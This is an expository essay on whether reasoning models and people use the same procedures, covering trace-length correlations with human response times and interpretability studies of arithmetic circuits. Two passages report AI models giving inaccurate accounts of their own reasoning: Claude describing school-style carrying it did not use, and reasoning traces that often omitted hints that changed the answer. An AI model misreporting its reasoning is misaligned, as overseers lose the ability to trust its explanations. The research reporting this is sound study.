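The more informative part of Hu and Wang's study is its problem-by-problem analysis of arithmetic. They compared addition with subtraction, sums without carrying with sums that require it, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers. People were slower on the harder problems in every pair, whether the problems were written in digits or in words. Testing two models gave 16 such comparisons at each of three effort settings. The models wrote more on the harder problems in 16, 16 and 15 of them.

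The total of 47 out of 48 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two models come from the same family and the three sets of comparisons largely repeat one another, as the effort setting barely changed the arithmetic traces. Still, 16 out of 16 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models just follow a fixed template. A model that did so would write about the same amount for 42 + 31 as for 47 + 38.

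Hu and Wang give the most emphasis to the result for carrying. People were reliably slower on sums with a carry when the numbers were written in digits (p = 0.007), but not when they were written in words (p = 0.26). GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern, with a significant effect for digits at every setting. When Hu and Wang pooled the two models, the effect for digits fell just short of significance. They argue that wordiness can't easily explain such a detailed match, and that the match improves as the model gets larger.

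However, a significant effect in one format and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the effects differ. With noisy data, two effects of the same size can easily fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Directly testing the difference between the formats, for both people and models, would settle this. The trend with size is also based on two models.

Even a perfect match on these four comparisons would be consistent with several procedures. One person adds 47 and 38 column by column from the right, writing 5 and carrying 1. Another adds the tens to get 70 and the ones to get 15, then combines them. For 42 + 31, the first person has nothing to carry, and the second only has to combine 70 and 3. Both people slow down when there is a carry, a third number, or more digits, so a model that slows down in all these cases could be using either method.

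### Whether the models learned how long to write

Language models train on text written by people, including worked solutions, and people write longer solutions to harder problems. A model might therefore have learned how long solutions to a given kind of problem usually are. The length of its reasoning traces would then match human effort because human effort affected the length of the examples it learned from.

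*HARP* (2024), a set of mathematics problems with human-written solutions, provides evidence for this explanation. All the models tested on it wrote more on harder problems, including those without special training in reasoning. The human solutions were also longer for harder problems, and the researchers suggest that models may have learned from such data how long to think.

Research on distillation counts against the simplest form of this idea. In distillation, developers train a student model to reproduce a teacher model's reasoning traces. If a model could acquire human-like effort by imitating text of the right length, students should inherit it from their teachers. According to Hu and Wang, an earlier study by Yueqing Hu and colleagues found that they mostly do not. The average correlation with human response times was 0.64 for teachers trained by reinforcement learning and 0.34 for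 their students, although the students' traces still looked like extended reasoning. Hu and Wang conclude that the match with human response times comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns for itself how much reasoning a problem needs.

The correlation drops sharply but is still 0.34, so some of the match with human response times remains after distillation. Developers use distillation mainly to make cheaper models, and the problems that are hard for a less capable student may differ from those that are hard for its teacher or a person. To isolate the effect of the training method, researchers would have to compare models of the same size and similar accuracy.

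DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 allow something close to that comparison, because they share a base model but V3 lacks R1's training in reasoning. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested both models and told V3 to think step by step. Trace length correlated with human response time at 0.327 for R1 and 0.197 for V3. Hu and Wang would expect the correlation to be higher for R1, but with only 160 problems the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.217). Reinforcement learning may strengthen the match between trace length and response time, but there is little evidence that it creates the match, since V3 already showed some of it.

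### Problems without visible signs of difficulty

Arthur chose his task to exclude another shortcut. The form of a logic problem often shows how hard it is, so a model could detect a hard form and write more without doing more useful work. For example, a syllogism that begins "All A are B; all B are C" is easier than one that begins "Some A are not B; all C are B". Abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for some facts, has no such form to detect.

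In one of Arthur's problems, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. Participants chose between two explanations, that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance. The ringing phone is the better explanation. Each of the 120 participants answered 40 of the 160 problems.

People have to read a problem before they can answer it, and length alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in response time (a correlation of 0.669). Arthur therefore removed the effect of length from both response times and trace lengths before comparing them. Hu and Wang's within-task correlations include no such adjustment, so part of their match may come from reading. (The adjustment isn't always fair. In arithmetic, longer numbers make the problem both longer and harder, and removing the effect of length would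 remove some of the difficulty as well.)

After the adjustment, all seven reasoning models still showed a significant correlation, from 0.229 for Qwen3-32B to 0.552 for GPT-OSS-120B. Model size did not predict the strength of the correlation. GPT-OSS-20B had the second highest, at 0.41, ahead of models more than thirty times as large.

The figure of 0.552 should be compared with the highest value any theory could reach, because response times from a limited number of people contain random variation that even a perfect theory could not predict. Arthur estimated this limit by splitting the participants into two halves and checking how well the average times of one half predicted those of the other. Trace length in GPT-OSS-120B, the best-matching model, accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation that any theory could explain. The remaining 65 per cent consists of systematic differences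 in human response times between problems that the model's trace length does not capture.

Models produce random variation too. In the main test, each model answered each problem once, always choosing the most probable next token. Arthur also had three of the models choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, using the settings their developers recommend, and averaged the trace lengths over 10 or 25 runs. The correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. The increase for R1 was slight and not significant. Studies that use a single run per problem may therefore underestimate the match.

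Arthur argues that the results provide firmer evidence of shared effort because abductive problems carry no formal signs of difficulty. This does rule out judging difficulty from a problem's form. But a model could still write more when its probabilities for the two answers were close, and a person could hesitate for the same reason. They would then agree about which explanations are close rivals without weighing them in the same way. The errors support at least that much agreement. People were right on 82.5 per cent of the problems that R1 solved and on 47.8 per cent of those it failed, which is no better than chance.

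The match largely disappeared in a more unusual task. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used data from two experiments with made-up Italian words. In the first, 60 people saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, seemed closer to it in meaning. In the second, another 60 people saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. These choices are partly predictable, even though they feel arbitrary, because people are sensitive to word fragments that tend to go with certain meanings.

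The researchers gave both experiments to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini under two sets of instructions, and correlated the number of reasoning tokens with human response times. The eight correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.28. Only the highest was significant (p = 0.046), and a result like that would occur by chance fairly often in eight tests.

Each experiment had only 50 items, so the null results do not rule out a modest correlation. If the true correlation were 0.327, as for R1 in Arthur's study, a test of this size would detect it about two times in three. It would almost always detect a true correlation of 0.57, the average in the original study. For R1, all four correlations were between −0.10 and 0.21, so the stronger correlation clearly does not extend to this task.

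People and models may find different items hard because they respond to different features of a word. In the first experiment, neither reasoning model agreed with individual participants significantly more often than chance, so there was no weak equivalence. Models also read an invented word in pieces, which software called a tokenizer chooses by frequency. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits *mesetta* into "mes" and "etta", which happens to be a real Italian ending, but it splits *silargloipe* into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", which mean nothing.

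### Attempts at the same problem

All these correlations compare one problem with another, so they show which problems receive more effort, but not what happens when a person or model gets stuck. Two people might agree on which crossword clues are hard, while one gives up on a hard clue after a minute and the other stares at it for an hour.

We have to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem to see whether people and reasoning models use additional effort differently, because a high correlation between response times and trace lengths across problems does not reveal this. On the grid puzzles, people spend longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, whereas models produce longer traces when they fail. On relational problems, successful attempts are longer for both.

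One possible cause is that people and models stop at different points. A person who is stuck may guess after a few seconds, making the failed attempt short, while a model may keep writing. *HARP* examined cases where models reached the maximum allowed length. Except for OpenAI's o1 models, whose reasoning was hidden, these models had either begun repeating the same sequence or started an endless list, such as checking an infinite set of numbers one by one. These tokens add to the count without bringing the model closer to an answer.

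Stopping rules can also create a match between systems that have nothing else in common. A person and a model might both solve puzzles by trial and error, stopping when something works. The person sketches diagrams, taking 3 seconds for each, while the model tries substitutions in an equation, using 50 tokens for each. If each try has a 1 in 2 chance of success on an easy puzzle and a 1 in 10 chance on a hard one, they will need an average of 2 tries for the easy puzzle and 10 for the hard one.

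| | Easy puzzle | Hard puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a try succeeds | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Person's average time | 6 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Model's average trace | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |

Both use five times as much effort on the hard puzzle. The ratios and the logarithms would still agree exactly on any number of further puzzles, as long as both had the same chance of success per try. The pair would pass even the stricter test of ratios, although one draws and the other does algebra. This is an example of mimicry, which more measurements of total effort would not reveal.

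### Difficulty, allocation and procedure

The findings bear on three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that many of the same problems are difficult for both people and reasoning models. This is well supported for arithmetic, logic and everyday explanation. It holds after Arthur's adjustment for length and across several families of models, and both the errors and the times support it. The pseudoword results show that the claim has limits, probably because people and models sometimes start with different information.

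The evidence is mixed on the stronger claim that people and models allocate effort in a similar way. Both spend more effort on harder problems, which is roughly what de Varda's group defends at the rational level. But the correlations don't show whether they do so in similar proportions, and the comparison of successful and failed attempts suggests that they can respond differently to being stuck. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes research in which models sometimes didn't even spend more effort on harder problems, though that work began from only 40 tasks.

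None of the studies supports the claim that people and models share a procedure, and none was designed to test it. They compare trace length with response time without first specifying two or more candidate procedures and working out where their profiles differ. A simple problem, such as adding the whole numbers from 1 to n, would allow such a test. Adding the numbers one at a time takes 9 additions when n is 10 and 39 when n is 40, while using the formula n(n + 1)/2 takes one addition, one multiplication and one division in both cases.

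If people's response times stayed nearly level as n grew while a model's trace kept lengthening, the two would be using different procedures on this problem, even if response times and trace lengths were highly correlated across arithmetic problems overall. If both grew in proportion to n, people and the model could each still be adding one number at a time. Even if the model's trace listed the running totals (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on), the list would identify the model's procedure only if the model used those totals to reach its answer.

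## Checking the verdict against a model's internal workings

An investigator can test whether a model uses the running totals in its trace by changing one of them and seeing whether the answer changes. Researchers can change the numbers inside a network in the same way, to look for intermediate steps that can't be detected from the time taken or the text written. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this work, explains behaviour in terms of circuits, which are groups of components that affect one another and together produce the behaviour. Some of the best-understood circuits are in very small networks that only do modular addition.

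### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do at 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping round at 113. It first memorised the 30% of possible pairs it was trained on, and began to get the other pairs right only much later in training. The researchers then worked out its method from the numbers inside it.

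The network represents each number as a point on a circle, using the cosine and sine of an angle. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, a has the angle wa and b has the angle wb. The network adds the two angles by multiplying cosines and sines:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

On a 12-hour face w is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The first formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2. The network then gives every possible answer c the score

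cos(w(a + b − c))

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

With 113 numbers in order around one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the numbers just above and below it 0.998, so a slight inaccuracy could change the result. The network instead adds up the scores from five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers just above and below it about −2. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies that correspond to these circles from the network, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

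Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the clock and described a second one, the pizza. They compared two similar networks that added numbers with perfect accuracy, wrapping round to 0 at 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply one input by the other. The other network's attention gave both inputs the same fixed weight, so it could not multiply them.

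The pizza procedure starts from the same circle but takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On the 12-hour face, the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on the line joining 1 and 7, and the midpoints for each other answer lie on a different line. The regions nearest to these lines look like slices of a pizza. The network can find the right line by doubling the midpoint's angle. The direction of 1 is 30° and that of 7 is 210°, and doubling either gives 60°, the position of 2. Absolute values are enough to do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for c is then about

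|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If two numbers are directly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line.

| Sum on a 12-hour face | Clock score for 2 | Clock score for 1 or 3 | Pizza score for 2 | Pizza score for 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
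| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

A pizza network with several circles can still answer correctly, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

The table implies that the score of the right answer should depend on the difference between the inputs in a pizza network but not in a clock network. To test this, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score varied among input pairs with the same difference and divided that by how much it varied over all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

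They also calculated how slightly changing each input's representation would affect the scores. A pizza network averages the inputs, so changing either one has the same effect. A clock network multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the fixed-attention network scored 99.37% and the ordinary one 33.36%.

In the third test, Zhong and colleagues removed everything from the input representations except one circle. The fixed-attention network's accuracy then dropped to zero when the two inputs differed by certain amounts, as the pizza procedure predicts. The other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

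None of this would show up in a timing experiment. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with a mix of fixed and ordinary attention, and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Two of these networks with the same width, one on each side of the switch, perform the same number of operations on every pair of numbers, so they are complexity equivalent.

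The two procedures do not cover every possibility either. Only about a third of the successful one-layer networks in these experiments represented numbers on circles. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### Whether the clock and the pizza are two algorithms

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the two kinds of network run the same algorithm. They grouped neurons by frequency and looked at the combined input to each group. In both kinds of network, these inputs formed a disc, as the midpoints in the pizza procedure do, even in the network that Zhong's group had published as an example of the clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

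According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025), the networks share a method in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only one number belongs to all the sets. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

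But Moisescu-Pareja's own measurements separate the two kinds of network. Moisescu-Pareja repeated the test of how scores respond to small changes in each input on many networks, then compared the two kinds using a statistic that is zero when two groups have the same distribution. The statistic was 0.775 for this test and 0.208 for the test based on differences between inputs. Results for the two kinds overlapped on both tests, so neither test can classify every network.

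The disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm, as it was for mergesort and insertion sort. The networks share an algorithm if we describe them as combining several partial clues to the answer, but they differ in degree if we ask whether they multiply their inputs or average them. Applying Pylyshyn's criterion of primitive operations would favour the finer description, since only one network's architecture provides multiplication in attention.

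Later work shows that an investigator could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a good fit. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the mathematical terms of the clock procedure account for 81% of the variation in the scores of an artificial pizza network, and that the pizza terms do equally well on an artificial clock network. Starting with the clock terms and measuring how much the pizza terms add to the fit is more informative. They added 19 percentage points for the artificial pizza network, but at most 0.12 for the trained networks in the study.

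The choice of mathematical tool can also make the same algorithm look different in two systems. Researchers who studied networks trained on modular multiplication found every possible frequency in them and concluded that multiplication used a quite different algorithm from addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had used a transform suited to addition. With a transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies appear, and the network can be seen to multiply by adding exponents. For example, to multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we can write 2 as 3² and 6 as 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7.

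### Addition in large language models

Small networks trained on one task may not be a good guide to language models, which learn arithmetic along with many other tasks. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One combined approximate values to get roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

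When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and Claude's training data presumably included many such explanations. As in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, this explanation reflects what people generally believe about the task, not how the model did it.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues gave a more sceptical account in the same year, arguing that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules with no single algorithm behind them. For instance, a neuron might respond when the answer is in a certain range, or when one of the numbers is even. No one rule is enough to determine the answer, but many rules together usually favour the right one.

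In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that models carry by using a heuristic that looks only one column ahead. A model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to predict each carry before computing the columns that produce it. With two numbers, the next column determines the carry unless its digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten if the digits are random. With three numbers, the carry also depends on columns further to the right when the digits add up to 8, 9, 18 or 19, which happens one time in five. The heuristic therefore works fairly well for adding two numbers and badly for adding three or more.

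The mistakes of larger models are consistent with such a weakness. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) sorted the addition errors of three leading models of 2025 and found that most came from either shifting one of the numbers sideways before adding or carrying wrongly, which meant carrying when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10. Together these accounted for 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A child who had misunderstood carrying would make the same mistake every time, as in Brown and Burton's subtraction data, but these models seemed to have a fixed chance of error at each close call. If that chance is 5%, a sum with ten close calls comes out right about 60% of the time.

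In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such errors inside Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so the quantity for the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. A slightly wrong estimate would still give the right carry at 1.51, but could give the wrong one at 1.98 or 2.02. The model's errors did cluster where this quantity was close to a whole number, and its final-layer states changed smoothly as the quantity increased. Wen and colleagues also used information decoded from these states to detect and correct many of the errors. This suggests that the states contained the information, although decoding it does not show that the model used it.

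A person who carries in the usual way never handles a quantity such as 1.51. Some networks are closer to the school method. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes a transformer that adds five-digit numbers by adding each pair of digits, working out whether there is a carry, and applying it. Because networks can differ in this way, we should be wary of any claim about how "language models" add. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns that even within one model, phrases such as "the addition circuit" can be shorthand that hides a more complicated arrangement.

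### Swapping internal states

Interventions can test a proposed algorithm more directly. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the network's internal states has the same effects as changing the corresponding variables in the algorithm. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which copies part of the internal state from one run of the network into another. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used this test to find out how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions such as which month is six months after August.

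The model could find the month six months after August in at least two ways. Earlier research had shown that it represents the months on a circle, so it might move six places round that circle, much as a clock network would. Or it might treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Both methods give the right answer in a single pass.

1. Write the candidate algorithm as a set of variables, such as the starting month, the number of months to add, and the sum.
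2. Look for a part of the model's internal state that corresponds to each variable. Feucht and colleagues trained a linear mapping to find it, which amounts to picking out a few directions in a layer's list of numbers.
3. Run the model on two questions and copy that part of the state from one run into the other. For example, copy the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April".
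4. Compare the model's answer with the algorithm's prediction. If the copied state really holds the starting month, the model should now answer December, which is two months after October. The proportion of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Swapping the starting month worked almost every time up to a point in layer 18, then its accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points. Swapping the answer began to work immediately after that point. The model therefore combines the two inputs there, but this result is compatible with both candidates.

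To separate them, Feucht and colleagues copied the state after layer 18 from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem. The state would contain February, or perhaps 2, if the model had already moved round the circle of months, and 14 if it had added. The model usually answered 14, sometimes 114, and never a month. Across all the month questions, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The swap also distinguished a sum of 9 from a sum of 21, although both correspond to September. In the other direction, copying the state from 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February.

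The swaps also showed which step caused some of the model's mistakes. Llama often fails on questions such as "Which month is twenty months after October?" For questions it got wrong, the swap still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that part of the layer. Disabling them reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, whereas disabling all the other neurons in that part reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that work on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *A Geometric Calculator*, a post by Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, illustrates this with 6 + 8. On the circle of five, 6 is at 1 and 8 is at 3, so the answer, 14, is at 4. On the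 circle of ten, 14 is also at 4. Together with the positions on the larger circles, these identify the answer as 14.

This result helps reconcile the earlier accounts. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already proposed that three mid-sized models add by a version of the clock procedure. Two of the 28 neurons detect only whether the sum is odd or even, so someone who examined them alone could reasonably call each one a heuristic. The circle of ten gives the last digit and the larger circles give the rough size, much like the two paths in Claude. The "bag of heuristics" may therefore describe the parts of an algorithm. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not work out how it converts the sum into a month.

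### When several algorithms pass the test

Méloux and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that such methods do not lead to a unique explanation. In their experiments, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the causal test for one network. Suppose a network reports whether exactly one of two switches is on. One algorithm checks whether at least one switch is on and whether both are. Another checks whether only the first is on and whether only the second is. Both algorithms pass the test if an investigator can find and swap a state for each of these four conditions.

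Some of this variety is harmless. Chalmers accepted that a system has a causal organisation at several levels. An algorithm that adds 8 and 6 and one that finds positions on circles can therefore both be true of Llama, because the second explains how the model carries out a step of the first. The problem arises when two algorithms describe incompatible steps at the same level. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework in which researchers check an explanation against several complementary criteria. Psychologists try to deal with mimicry in the same way.

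*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) raises a more basic objection to the second step of the test, the search for states that correspond to variables. It proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm matches any network perfectly if the mapping can be as complicated as the investigator likes. It also reports nearly perfect accuracy even with networks whose internal numbers were random. This is possible because a layer's state usually still contains enough information to identify the input. A powerful mapping can recover the input, work out the value of any variable in the proposed algorithm, and then produce whatever state leads to the predicted answer. The match can therefore be perfect even if only the mapping carries out the algorithm.

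Anderson's argument about mental representations relied on a similar freedom, which came from the theorist's choice of processes.

Investigators can respond by allowing only simple mappings, such as the linear ones Feucht and colleagues used. Sutter and colleagues agree that this is reasonable if there are grounds to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they say, investigators may have to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. The restriction is a linking assumption, so it needs support from outside the experiment.

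Investigators can also run the same search on an untrained network, where it should fail unless the mapping itself is performing the computation. Testing on new examples of the same task is less useful, because Sutter's mappings also worked on examples they had not been trained on. A test on a different task is harder to pass by accident. Feucht and colleagues fitted separate mappings for problems about months and for ordinary sums, then swapped states between the two. Nothing in the fitting would have made the model answer 14 to a new sum.

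Determining whether two models share a mechanism may not require settling on a single description of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method for estimating whether two models share a mechanism without first interpreting either one, and demonstrates it on toy models and pre-trained language models. The method could show that the models share a mechanism, but not what steps it consists of.

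### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A reasoning trace is easier to change than an internal state, because it is text. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut traces short, inserted mistakes, or replaced the text with meaningless filler, then checked whether the models' answers changed. The models relied heavily on the trace for some tasks, but gave mostly the same answers without it on others.

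In 2025, another group at Anthropic tested reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the group checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%, so most traces left out something that had changed the answer. These models are no longer current, and a hint is a special kind of influence, so the percentages may not apply to arithmetic in newer models.

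The two kinds of test answer different questions, because a trace can omit an influence and still contain calculations that the model needs.

Changing a running total can show whether the model's answer depends on it. For the numbers from 1 to 5, the totals are 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. If an experimenter changes the 10 to 20 and lets the model continue, a model that adds the next number to the last total will write 25, while one that already has the answer from the formula n(n + 1)/2 will write 15. A model that uses the totals but corrects the mistake will also write 15, so the experimenter should also try smaller changes and read what the model writes after each one.

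If changing the totals in the model's trace changes its answers to match, the number of totals is a sensible measure of the model's steps. The number of tokens is a poor measure, because the model may use five tokens for one addition and thirty for the next. An experimenter can check this by shortening the text around the totals. If the answers stay the same, the removed tokens were not steps in the calculation. If the answers don't depend on the totals, trace length cannot be the resource profile of the algorithm that produced them.

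Conversely, a model can carry out several steps while producing a single token. Llama, for example, adds and then converts the sum to a month within one pass. Counting tokens gives one step for this, or none if the model answers without writing a trace.

### Degrees of equivalence between people and networks

Nobody can copy part of a thought from one person into another, so comparing a model with people requires a different kind of evidence about the people. Philippe Schyns, Lukas Snoek and Christoph Daube proposed ranking this evidence in three degrees in *Degrees of algorithmic equivalence between the brain and its DNN models* (2022), a paper about networks that recognise images. The first degree is a match in behaviour or brain responses, the second is a match in the input features that produce those responses, and the third is a match in the algorithm that processes those features.

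For example, a person and a network might both recognise a colleague in every photograph. If the person relies on the eyes and the network on the hairstyle, they reach only the first degree. An experimenter can detect this difference by covering parts of the face. If both rely on the eyes, they reach the second degree, but they could still compare the eyes with stored examples in different ways.

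The first degree is as weak for brain recordings as it is for answers. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) notes that very different vision models get similar scores for how well they match activity in the brain's visual areas, so the scores may not show which model is more like a brain.

The correlations between trace length and response time also belong to the first degree. Hu and Wang's finding that carrying slows people down and lengthens models' traces comes closer to the second degree, because it identifies a feature of the problem that affects both. Following Schyns's order, an experimenter could next vary whether a column adds up to 8, 9 or 10 and see whether people and models have trouble at the same boundary. Even if they did, they might be using different algorithms, with a person carrying a 1 where Qwen3-4B rounds an estimate.

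### A combined protocol

Timing and interventions can test different claims, as these examples show.

| Claim | What timing or trace length can do | What further evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| A person finds a month by reciting the names one by one | Refute it, if response time does not rise with the number of months | Intermediate states, from reports or errors |
| A model writes out a sum from 1 to n one number at a time | Refute it, if the trace does not grow with n | That changing a running total changes the answer |
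| A model finds a month in one pass by adding and then converting | Nothing, because every such pass has about the same cost | That swapping in a different sum changes the month as predicted |
| A person and a model both find a month by adding and then converting | Refute it for the person, if times do not fit the two stages | That the model uses the sum, and that the person's errors or reports fit the same stages |

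The last claim needs timing for the person and interventions for the model. An investigator can test it in this order.

1. Choose the level of description and write out the rival procedures for both systems. For months after August, a person might recite the names, add and convert, or simply remember the answer.
2. Work out where the procedures differ in resource use. Reciting takes longer with every extra month. Adding to 8 and subtracting 12 when necessary requires an extra step from the fifth month onwards, because 8 + 5 is the first sum above 12. Remembering the answer requires neither.
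3. Time the person, after checking the linking assumption on a separate task. A steady rise would count against adding and converting, and a jump at the fifth month would support it.
4. If the model writes a trace, change the intermediate results in it. If it answers in one pass, swap internal states, using a simple mapping and an untrained network as a control.
5. Test the surviving procedure on a related task that played no part in fitting the mapping, as Feucht and colleagues did with ordinary sums.
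6. Compare errors. Most of Llama's mistakes on additions of up to twelve months occur when the answer has to pass December. If a person also makes most mistakes there, this supports a shared second stage.
7. State the level at which the match holds. A person who passes all these tests shares with Llama the two stages of adding and converting. The person may still remember that 8 + 6 is 14, while the model finds it on several circles at once, so the two would not be strongly equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense.
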